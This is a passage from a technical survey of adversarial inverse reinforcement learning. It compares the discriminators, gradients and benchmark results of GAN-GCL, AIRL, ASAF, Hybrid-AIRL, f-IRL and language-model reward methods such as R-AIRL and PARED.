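Finn and colleagues proposed their GAN without testing it. In 2017 Fu and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test and named the method GAN-GCL. GAN-GCL worked on only the simplest of four tasks. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies the same kind of discriminator to single steps instead of whole trajectories. AIRL did well on all four tasks, but its link to maximum-entropy IRL is weaker.

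### The first test of GAN-GCL

For each simulated task, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, hid that reward, and gave every imitation method 50 of the expert's demonstrations. All the methods used trust region policy optimisation for the policy and the same number of samples. The scores are average total rewards over five runs, so higher is better:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
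|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

A random policy scored −654.5 on Pendulum, −108.1 on Ant and −11.5 on Swimmer. GAN-GCL closed about 83% of the gap between the random and expert scores on Pendulum, 35% on Ant, and less than 1% on Swimmer. Its learned rewards also worked poorly for training new policies. On an ant with two disabled legs, a policy trained on GAN-GCL's reward scored about −44, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward.

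The inventors of a rival method ran the test, and they describe their GAN-GCL as a direct implementation of the 2016 proposal. Guided cost learning had already worked with whole trajectories on a robot, but it was helped by regularisers and a policy that started near the demonstrations. The poor scores are therefore stronger evidence against the plain algorithm than against all trajectory-level methods.

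### Why whole trajectories are hard to classify

Fu and colleagues blame high variance and overfitting. The variance is high because a trajectory's importance weight is a product of ratios, one per step, each dividing the action's probability under the model by its probability under the policy. Suppose the steps are independent and each ratio averages 1 over the policy's samples. If the squared ratio averages 1.1, the variance is 0.1 for a single step. For a trajectory of 100 steps, the variance of the weight is 1.1^100 − 1, or about 13,800.

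For example, let each ratio be 1.32 or 0.68 with equal probability. A typical trajectory has 50 of each, which gives it a weight of about 0.005. The average weight is still 1, because rare trajectories have very large weights. As in the earlier example with a poorly chosen q, most batches contain none of these trajectories, so their estimates of Z are too low.

Plain importance sampling needs about 10 samples to estimate Z with a typical error of 10% in the one-step case, and about 1.4 million trajectories with 100 steps. Each figure is the chi-squared divergence divided by the square of the error. Block and Shetty proved that when only this divergence is known, no estimator can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

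They also found a more precise measure for particular distributions, which they call integrated coverage. It depends on how much of the target's probability lies where the ratio of target to sampling density is large. It can give a lower requirement than the chi-squared divergence and still applies when that divergence is infinite.

A rough estimate needs far fewer samples, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In the example, the steps are independent and each adds about 0.05 to the KL divergence. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of about exp(KL) samples, 100 steps require about 160 trajectories and 200 steps about 26,000. Kang gives the same warning about importance sampling over trajectories in reinforcement learning. Real steps are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, and the size of the problem on Ant or Swimmer may differ.

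The relative weights in GAN-GCL's discriminator cannot exceed 2, so none become enormous. But small differences between the model and the policy still accumulate until nearly every classification is certain. In the example, D is either 0.57 or 0.41 for a single step, but about 0.005 for a typical generated trajectory and about 0.99 for a typical trajectory from the model. The generator's reward is the log-odds, which have a standard deviation of about 3.3 across the generated trajectories, compared with 0.33 for one step.

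As already described, a flexible cost can overfit when there are few demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, a trajectory-level discriminator has only 50 positive examples. If each demonstration has 100 steps, a step-level discriminator has 5,000, although neighbouring steps resemble each other. Fu and colleagues report that the trajectory discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal, but their benchmark does not separate the effect of overfitting from that of the variance.

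Another remedy is to compress the trajectory. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, kept the form of GAN-GCL's discriminator but applied it to a few summary measurements per episode, such as average speed. The policy's density over these measurements has no formula, so they estimated it from stored episodes, giving up the exact density on which the 2016 proof relies. They report that this discriminator alone did worse than their full method, which gives the policy a random input to produce more varied behaviour.

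### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL starts from the fact that a trajectory's log-odds are a sum over steps. Write f for the learned reward, which replaces −c. Then

log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = Σ_t [f(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)] + constant

AIRL uses each term of this sum as the log-odds of a separate classification:

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Solving for D gives the step-level discriminator:

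D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Training alternates between discriminator and policy as in GAIL, except that the discriminator learns only f and the policy's reward for each step is the log-odds, f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Over an episode, the policy's expected reward is

𝔼_π[Σ_t (f(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t))]

This is the expected total of f plus the policy's causal entropy. As in GAN-GCL, this identity holds for any f, so the part of the method that trains the policy remains exact.

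The discriminator's half of the equivalence does not carry over to single steps. Kang points out that restricting the trajectory classifier to one step does not yield this step classifier. The true classifier for one step would have to account for every time at which that step could occur and every history that could precede it.

### How the generator gets back into the reward

Let ρ_E(s) be the share of the expert's steps that occur in state s, and ρ_π(s) the corresponding share for the policy. The expert's state–action pairs have density ρ_E(s) π_E(a | s), and the policy's have density ρ_π(s) π(a | s). AIRL's formula contains π(a | s) but not ρ_π(s), which the algorithm cannot compute. The gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to f(s, a) is

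−(1 − D(s, a)) · [ρ_E(s) π_E(a | s) − ρ_π(s) exp(f(s, a))]

This has the same form as the trajectory-level gradient, with ρ_π(s) exp(f(s, a)) in place of the model's density. For a fixed policy and a fully flexible f, the gradient is zero when

exp(f(s, a)) = π_E(a | s) · ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)

Ni and colleagues derive the same result, though their printed equation has f where it should have exp(f). The result no longer depends on the policy's action probabilities, but it still depends on how often the policy visits each state. The optimal f in AIRL therefore changes until the policy visits states as often as the expert does, whereas the optimal cost in GAN-GCL is the same for any generator that covers the demonstrations.

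Consider one action in each of two states:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability of the action | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expert's share of visits | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Early policy's share of visits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal f for the early policy | 0.36 | −1.61 |
| Optimal f once the visits match | −0.11 | −0.69 |

The difference between the two values of f shrinks from 1.97 to 0.59, although the expert has not changed. Only comparisons between states depend on the policy. Within a single state, the ratio of visits is the same for every action, so the differences between actions stay the same.

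The dependence on visits helps imitation. With an optimal f, the policy's reward is the log of the expert's state–action density divided by the policy's own, so the policy receives more reward for entering states that it visits less often than the expert does. An optimal unconstrained discriminator has the same log-odds, so the density term in AIRL changes what f represents but not the policy's reward. This may help explain why AIRL and GAIL scored similarly, although GAIL converts D into a reward with a different formula.

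### What f contains at convergence

Once the policy matches the expert, the ratio of visits is 1 and f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). If the expert follows maximum causal entropy, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. Q(s, a) is the expert's value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its overall value of being in s, both under the true reward and with the entropy bonus included. In state A, the action with probability 0.9 has an advantage of −0.11, and an action with the remaining probability of 0.1 has an advantage of −2.30.

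Fu and colleagues found the same thing in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state and 0 elsewhere. When the reward in AIRL depended on both states and actions, AIRL learned an advantage function instead of the true reward.

In the original environment, a policy trained with the advantage as its reward and an entropy bonus of weight one reproduces the expert. But Kang observes that the advantage contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, which maximum likelihood could estimate directly from the demonstrations. The advantage also depends on the environment's dynamics, because it includes the value of whatever follows as well as the immediate reward. When Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze, policies trained on rewards of this kind tried to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

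To separate the two parts, Fu and colleagues write f as g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Here g is meant to be the reward and h the value of a state. Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward is called shaping. It never changes which policy is best, so we cannot tell a reward from its shaped versions using demonstrations. If g depends only on the state, it can recover the true reward up to a constant and be used to train policies under new dynamics. This requires that the true reward also depends only on the state, that the original dynamics are deterministic and connect all states through chains of shared predecessors, and that training reaches the global optimum. On the imitation benchmark, restricting g to the state lowered AIRL's score from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3 on Ant and from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on HalfCheetah.

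### How far AIRL is still maximum-entropy IRL

The exact likelihood gradient requires the model's own distribution of state–action pairs. AIRL uses ρ_π(s) exp(f(s, a)) instead. This is correct only if the policy visits each state as often as the model would and exp(f(s, a)) sums to one over actions in every state. An ordinary neural network does not guarantee that sum. GAN-GCL can correct the overall scale of its model with a single learned Z, but AIRL needs a separate correction for each state, which it must learn as part of f.

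A task with one state, one step and two actions illustrates the difference. Let the expert choose the actions with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and let f be 0 for both. The best policy for this f chooses each action half the time. In GAN-GCL, a fully trained policy like this one would make the discriminator's gradient exactly half the likelihood gradient. Here exp(f) adds up to 2, so D is 2/3 instead of 1/2:

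| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gradient for f | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| AIRL's gradient for f | 0.067 | 0.267 |

A descent step on the likelihood raises f for the expert's preferred action. An AIRL step lowers f for both actions, but lowers it more for the action the expert doesn't prefer. In a one-step task, only the difference in f between the two actions matters, so the policy still improves. In a task with several steps, lowering f for every action in a state also makes that state less attractive.

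Gleave and Toyer prove that AIRL's discriminator does follow the maximum-entropy likelihood under certain conditions:

- The environment is deterministic.
- Later rewards are not discounted.
- f is already the advantage function for some reward.
- The policy is optimal for that reward with the entropy bonus.

Then exp(f) equals the policy, D is one half everywhere, and the gradient is half the likelihood gradient, as in GAN-GCL. Gleave and Toyer add that f may never be an advantage function during training. They regard the theorem as an intuition for why AIRL often works, not a proof that it converges. Researchers also routinely apply AIRL to problems with discounting, which the theorem does not cover.

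Ni and colleagues deny the equivalence because AIRL's importance weights are biased when it is not at the global optimum. Gleave and Toyer's theorem provides some exceptions, since f can be the advantage for a wrong reward while the policy is optimal for that reward. But training does not keep f in this form, so the exceptions do little to justify AIRL's actual updates. The objection is therefore stronger against AIRL than against GAN-GCL.

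Kang describes AIRL as a local surrogate, which fits these results better than asserting or denying equivalence outright. AIRL uses one term from the trajectory's log-odds because this term gives the right policy objective and a discriminator gradient of a similar form. Kang proves that this gradient equals the maximum-entropy gradient if the sampler-consistency condition described earlier holds and ρ_π(s) exp(f(s, a)) matches the model's own distribution.

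### Conflicting benchmark results

Ni and colleagues also compared AIRL with other methods on four simulated robots, with much worse results for AIRL. They used 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations and three runs of each method. The figures are percentages of the expert's total reward, and each range covers the three amounts of data:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0–16 | 0–8 | 0–2 | 0–47 |
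| AIRL | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Free discriminator, mode-seeking | 91–94 | 47–49 | 41–71 | 60–65 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 92–94 | 88–91 | 91–98 | 54–81 |
| f-IRL, mode-covering version | 90–93 | 90 | 94–97 | 82–84 |

The last row is their own method, which adjusts a reward until the policy visits each state as often as the expert does. The simpler maximum-entropy baseline trains the policy for a few episodes on the current reward, then raises the reward of the expert's states and lowers the reward of the policy's states. It has no discriminator and uses the same approximate update, without importance weights, that Kim and Bengio used for images. The baseline still reached about 90% or more of the expert's reward on three of the four robots.

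In Fu and colleagues' test, AIRL had reached 81% of the expert's score on Ant and 102% on HalfCheetah. Ni and colleagues rewrote AIRL to use soft actor-critic instead of trust region policy optimisation, so that all the methods would use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave it a state-only reward and at most 16 demonstrations, whereas Fu and colleagues used a state–action reward and 50 demonstrations for their main results.

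The state-only reward is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Fu and colleagues' state-only version still reached 71% of the expert's score on Ant. Some of the gap on HalfCheetah comes from Ni and colleagues' stronger expert, which scored about 12,000, compared with 1,811 for Fu and colleagues' expert. Ni and colleagues' AIRL scored about 2,300 there, higher than the original AIRL's 1,840, though the two versions of the task may differ. On Ant their AIRL scored below zero, which the expert's strength cannot explain.

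The way episodes end may also have contributed. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations treat the reward after an episode ends as zero. With an optimal discriminator, AIRL's average reward per step is negative until the policy matches the expert, so a policy can increase its total reward by falling over and ending the episode early. AIRL made real progress only on HalfCheetah, the only one of the four robots whose episodes continue after a fall. But the method with a free discriminator has a similar reward and did well on Hopper, so episode endings cannot be the whole explanation unless the two implementations handled them differently.

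Ni and colleagues report that AIRL failed on three robots even after "tremendous tuning" of its learning rates and memory of past steps, and they cite two other papers with similar findings. They also could not reproduce AIRL's published result on the ant with disabled legs. The two benchmarks suggest that AIRL can imitate well but depends heavily on its implementation. Neither benchmark supports a trajectory-level GAN, since Ni and colleagues did not include GAN-GCL.

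Ni and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards could train a new policy from scratch. On HalfCheetah, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward reached −3% of the expert's score, while one trained on the maximum-entropy baseline's reward reached 96%. They did not run this test for AIRL on the other three robots, where its original policies had already failed.

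## Later methods that keep, replace or drop the density term

The 2016 discriminator combines a learned numerator, exp(−c_θ)/Z, with the generator's known density q. Among later adversarial methods, *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor et al., 2026) keeps AIRL's single-step discriminator but changes how it is trained. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (ASAF; Barde, Pineau et al., 2020) replaces exp(−c_θ)/Z with a second policy, so it doesn't need Z. Fanconi et al. and Wiliński et al. left the density out of their rewards for language models, although a language model's probabilities are easy to compute.

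| Method | Generator's density in the discriminator? | What the discriminator learns | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | Yes, for whole trajectories | A cost and Z | Cost and policy |
| Hybrid-AIRL | Yes, for single steps | A reward for each step | Reward and policy |
| ASAF | Yes, for trajectories, parts of them or single steps | A policy | That policy |
| R-AIRL | No | A score for each token in its context | Reward and language model |
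| PARED | No | A score for eight features of a response | Reward and language model |
| f-IRL | No | A ratio of state densities | A separate reward, and a policy |

### AIRL with added supervision

Several methods extend AIRL without changing the density term. Empowerment-regularised AIRL (2018) replaces AIRL's free shaping function with an estimate of empowerment, the control an agent has over future outcomes. Option-based versions build the policy from several sub-policies that can each act for many steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a 2020 extension to a broader class of regularisers. These methods keep the single-step approximation. Ni and colleagues list both AIRL and the empowerment version among the methods with biased importance weights.

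Silue and colleagues wanted a reward for two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, where the only feedback comes at the end of each hand. They found that AIRL's reward was not informative enough. Their method, Hybrid-AIRL, adds a supervised term to each loss:

policy loss = (1 − α) × AIRL's policy loss + α × cross-entropy with the expert's actions

discriminator loss = (1 − β) × AIRL's discriminator loss + β × 𝔼_E[(f(s, a) − r(s, a))²]

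Here r is the task's true reward and 𝔼_E is an average over the expert's data. The second addition is there because adversarial training alone does not guarantee that f agrees with r.

The policy's extra term is behavioural cloning, which agrees with AIRL's objective at the solution, where the policy matches the expert. The discriminator's extra term generally conflicts with AIRL's objective there, because AIRL's f converges to log π_E(a | s) rather than to the true reward r. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the true reward is −1 at every step, but AIRL's f would be −0.11 for an action that the expert takes 90% of the time. Training the discriminator on both losses would give a value between the two. The extra term also needs the true reward, which is normally unavailable in IRL, so Silue and colleagues set β to zero for poker.

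Cloning also soon makes the policy resemble the expert, so the discriminator is trained on few bad actions. Silue and colleagues therefore add noise to the policy's actions, with a lot at the start of each batch and little at the end. Their formula for D still contains the density of the policy without noise, but a flexible f compensates for the difference, as it does for any misreported density.

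The researchers tested the learned poker rewards by training new agents on them from scratch. These agents played against a library's default agent, which had learned from the game's winnings. Results are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 per hand, while the one trained on AIRL's reward lost 693. Hybrid-AIRL did much better than AIRL, but the opponent was not a strong poker program. The learned rewards also drew on a dataset of more than a million human decisions, which the opponent did not have. That dataset contains no usable folds, because players don't reveal folded cards.

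On MountainCar, adding a little behavioural cloning (weight α ≈ 0.1) helped, but α = 1 hurt because it removes the adversarial game. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right and did not favour coasting in any state, so a new agent trained on it never learned to rock the car back and forth. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured each of the three actions in some part of the state space.

### A policy in the numerator

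ASAF keeps the generator's density but replaces the cost with a trainable policy π̃. If π is the policy that produced the current trajectories, the discriminator is

D(τ) = Π_t π̃(a_t | s_t) / [Π_t π̃(a_t | s_t) + Π_t π(a_t | s_t)]

The starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, as in GAN-GCL. There is no Z because the probabilities of a policy's possible trajectories already add up to one.

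This is also true when the dynamics are random, so ASAF avoids one of GAN-GCL's errors. In the earlier gamble, the maximum-entropy trajectory model gave the agent a 90% chance of winning when the real chance was 50%. In ASAF, π̃ can change how often the agent gambles, but the chance of winning each gamble stays at 50%.

Training this discriminator also produces the policy, for the following reasons:

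1. For any fixed π that covers the expert's trajectories, the best numerator is the expert's own distribution. The best π̃ therefore acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits.
2. The generator's task is to match the expert's distribution. In GAN-GCL this takes reinforcement learning, because a cost rates trajectories but does not say how to produce them. π̃ is already a policy, so the generator can copy it.
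3. If π̃ equals the expert's policy, the copy makes D one half everywhere, which is the solution of the GAN game.

In practice, ASAF does not train the discriminator to its optimum. It collects trajectories with π, trains π̃ for a limited time to separate them from the demonstrations, copies π̃ into π, and repeats. π̃ is a softmax over a network's outputs for discrete actions and a Gaussian for continuous actions.

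The "soft advantage" in ASAF's name refers to log π̃(a | s). If the expert follows maximum causal entropy, this term equals the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) at the optimum, where Q and V include the entropy bonus. AIRL's unrestricted reward converges to the same function. ASAF does not separate a reward from the advantage, and Barde and colleagues leave that to future work.

### How ASAF relates to behavioural cloning

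At the start of each round the two policies are identical, so D is one half. The formula for the discriminator's gradient then simplifies to

∇L = −½ 𝔼_p[Σ_t ∇ log π̃(a_t | s_t)]

This is exactly half the gradient of behavioural cloning. The generated trajectories contribute nothing on average, because the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. If ASAF copied the policy after every small step, it would be behavioural cloning with half the learning rate. Goodfellow proved the same result for self-contrastive estimation.

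ASAF makes many updates between copies (50 passes over the data on the simpler tasks), and the generated trajectories affect the later updates. But with unlimited data and a flexible policy, ASAF and cloning have the same solution.

This weakens an argument that Barde and colleagues make for ASAF-1, the version that classifies single steps. They say it avoids cloning's compounding errors because it learns from the policy's trajectories as well as the expert's. In a state that only the policy visits, the discriminator's loss is highest when π̃ = π, so training moves π̃ away from what the policy did before. The loss doesn't indicate which action would lead back to the expert's states. A method with reinforcement learning can learn this from the rewards that follow.

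ASAF-1 also assumes that the expert and the policy visit each state equally often. Suppose that in some state the expert takes an action 80% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time. A fully trained ASAF-1 discriminator recovers the expert's 80% if the two visit the state equally often. It gives 74% if the expert visits four times as often as the policy, and 93% if the policy visits four times as often as the expert. The error disappears as the visit frequencies converge.

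### What normalisation contributes

Barde and colleagues also tried a single-step version with AIRL's unnormalised numerator, which they call ASQF. The ratio of visits in AIRL's optimal f is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when a softmax turns f into a policy:

π_E(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(f(s, a′))

In the earlier AIRL example, the expert took an action in state A with probability 0.9, and exp(f) for that action was 1.44. If there is only one other action, its exp(f) is 0.16. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.6, gives the expert's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, even though visits to state A did not match. In theory, ASQF is therefore exact in cases where ASAF-1 is approximate.

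In practice ASQF did worse, performing well on small problems but failing on Pommerman, a bomb-laying game whose observations have 960 dimensions. Barde and colleagues suggest that the sum over actions is hard to learn, because the discriminator needs examples of several different actions in each state. A normalised policy avoids this problem because its action probabilities always sum to one. AIRL's unnormalised numerator has the same form as ASQF's, so it may be one reason AIRL is hard to train.

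### Results without a reinforcement learning stage

With 10 demonstrations on simple control tasks, all versions of ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there. GAIL, AIRL and SQIL (which gives a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the policy's) sometimes reached a good level and then got worse. This matters because a user without the true reward cannot tell when to stop training.

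With 25 demonstrations for each of four simulated robots, ASAF-1 performed well on all four, but the whole-trajectory version learned slowly. It collected 25 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each for every update, whereas ASAF-1 updated after 2,000 steps. Barde and colleagues also gave ASAF-1 demonstrations from ant-robot experts at five skill levels, with scores from about 1,000 to 5,000. Its policy closely matched each expert, so it was imitating the demonstrator and not just finding behaviour that scored well.

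On Pommerman with 150 demonstrations, all three versions of ASAF beat GAIL, AIRL and SQIL, but so did behavioural cloning. The other comparisons were mainly against adversarial methods and SQIL. The experiments are therefore good evidence that imitation can work without reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that the discriminator improves on behavioural cloning.

The same construction works for other generators with normalised probabilities. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN, 2024) trains a language model to distinguish human responses from those of its previous version, and scores each response by the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's. Direct Discriminative Optimization (2025) builds a discriminator for image models from a similar ratio of probabilities under a trainable model and a fixed copy. Both methods improve the generator without producing a separate reward.

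### Learning the policy's density as well

In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a discriminator that compares a flow-matching model's errors under its expert and policy settings, as in their earlier FM-IRL. The discriminator does not use the policy's density, even though the policy is a Gaussian with a simple density formula. One advantage over AIRL is that the learned model covers how often the policy visits each state. However, a flow-matching error is only a proxy for a log-density.

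The reward is the difference between the two errors, divided by a temperature of 0.1. A temperature below 1 pushes D closer to 0 or 1, although Wan and colleagues say that it keeps D from saturating at those values. An error difference of 0.5 would give D = 0.62 without the temperature and D = 0.99 with it.

The flow-matching model also generates an expert-like action in every state the policy visits, and a second loss moves the policy towards that action. This provides the local guidance that ASAF-1 lacks in unfamiliar states, although the generated actions can be poor if the training data contains no similar demonstrations. The second loss is a squared distance, so if the model generates left and right equally often, this loss on its own is lowest for an action midway between them.

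Wan and colleagues report that the method beat strong baselines on six navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, and that training with both losses worked better than training with either alone. Only the Gaussian policy is used after training.

### Language-model rewards without token probabilities

A density-aware discriminator is possible in principle for language models. For a prompt x and a response y, its log-odds would be

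r(x, y) − log Z(x) − log π(y | x)

This is awkward for text because each prompt has its own partition function, so a single learned bias is not enough. The log-probability of a long response is also a large negative number. If a response has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, log π is −250, and the learned r − log Z must be close to −250 for D to be near one half.

The discriminator in R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, is a language model with an output layer that gives one score per token. Although R-AIRL is named after AIRL, it does not use token probabilities. The training labels depend partly on whether answers agree with the expert's, and the negative examples include corrupted expert solutions.

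An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics shows how much the labels matter. The second column gives the probability that a correct solution receives a higher reward than an incorrect one. Random rewards would give 50%.

| Labels | Problems solved at first attempt | Correct solution ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Source only (expert or policy) | 31% | 62% |
| Source and answer agreement | 56% | 77% |
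| The same, with corrupted symbols | 56% | 85% |

With ordinary GAN labels, the reward barely correlates with correctness. The relabelled discriminator learns something closer to a measure of how good the reasoning is, which can remain useful even if the policy learns to write like the expert. The discriminator no longer learns a maximum-entropy cost, because its target is not the expert's distribution.

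Fanconi and colleagues used the finished reward to choose the best of 16 solutions. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and reward spacing. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, was for a policy that had trained badly. For the best version of the same model, the gain was smaller, from 85.8% to 88.8%.

They also tested whether a sudden drop in reward locates a mistake. They changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the largest drop. With the Llama model and a reward every 15 tokens, the largest drop was within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. But the discriminator had trained on similar corruptions, so the test is weak evidence of how well it finds natural mistakes.

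To stabilise training, Fanconi and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for 250 steps, then updated it three times for each policy update and reused stored responses. Rewarding every token was still unstable, which they attribute to classification errors on individual tokens. They warn that a discriminator accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if the policy is also solving more problems. When a program could check the final answers, training on that check outperformed R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

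### A reward on a few named features

PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, could not simply add the density term, because its discriminator receives only eight features of a response. A language model gives the probability of a particular text, but the density term would need the probability of a set of feature values, which is the sum of the probabilities of every text that shares them.

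PARED's discriminator is a logistic classifier on the features, their squares and their pairwise products. Wiliński and colleagues show that it does no better than chance exactly when the averages of these quantities are the same for the expert and the policy. PARED can therefore fail to distinguish two sets of responses that differ in ways the features do not capture. Wiliński and colleagues state that PARED estimates neither a partition function nor a free-form cost.

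The policy maximises log D minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the best policy would be proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · D(y)^(1/β)

The reward thus adjusts a reference model, whereas the cost in maximum-entropy IRL defines the whole distribution. If the policy matched the expert and D were one half everywhere, the KL term would pull the policy back towards the reference.

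Named features let a user see what the reward favours. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator, the model learned to write long answers. The cause was visible in the weights, where length had coefficients of 2.57 for adult readers and 3.75 for children. The discriminator eventually ranked the model's answers above the expert's about 92% of the time. Without the length feature, freezing made little difference; the fine-tuned Qwen model had a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. Wiliński and colleagues observed no instability from alternating updates to the model and the discriminator.

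The results only partly support the idea that PARED works by matching features. When training started from the original Qwen model, the measured distance between the policy's and the expert's features fell by 69% on dialogue and 78% on UltraFeedback. For Gemma it fell by only 10%. When training started from fine-tuned models, the distance increased, even though this starting point gave Qwen its highest win rate on dialogue, as judged by another language model.

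### Differentiating the matching objective directly

f-IRL, the method of Ni and colleagues, keeps the reward outside the discriminator. It trains a policy on the current reward r_θ, uses an ordinary discriminator to estimate the ratio of the expert's state density to the policy's, and then changes r_θ to bring the two densities closer. For a policy that is optimal for r_θ with an entropy bonus of weight α, they derived the exact gradient of the mismatch:

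∇L(θ) = (1/(αT)) cov_τ(Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t))

Here ρ_E and ρ_θ are the state densities of the expert and the policy, T is the number of steps, and the covariance is over the policy's trajectories. The function h depends on the measure of mismatch, with h(u) = −u for KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_θ) and h(u) = 1 − log u for the reverse divergence. In both cases, a gradient step raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

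For a one-step task with α = 1, the first choice of h gives exactly the maximum-entropy gradient. Suppose two actions lead to different final states, the expert chooses them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and both rewards are 0, so the policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The density ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.3). In the same situation, AIRL's gradient was (0.067, 0.267).

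When the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so h is constant and the covariance is zero. The reward then stops changing, whereas GAIL's reward becomes the same everywhere. With the reverse divergence, an unnormalised expert density is also enough, because the missing constant does not affect the covariance.

The exact gradient requires a policy that is fully optimal for each new reward, which practical training only approximates. Ni and colleagues also found that the gradient was not very informative when the policy was far from the expert, so on the robot tasks they included expert trajectories when computing the covariance, as guided cost learning adds them to its samples. This biases the gradient until the policy's distribution matches the expert's.

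Policies trained from scratch on f-IRL's rewards reached 82% to 102% of the expert's score on the four robots. Those trained on the simpler maximum-entropy baseline's rewards reached 79% to 96%. On the ant with two disabled legs, f-IRL's reward led to a score of 141.1 and the baseline's to 145.5, both less than half the score achieved with the true reward.
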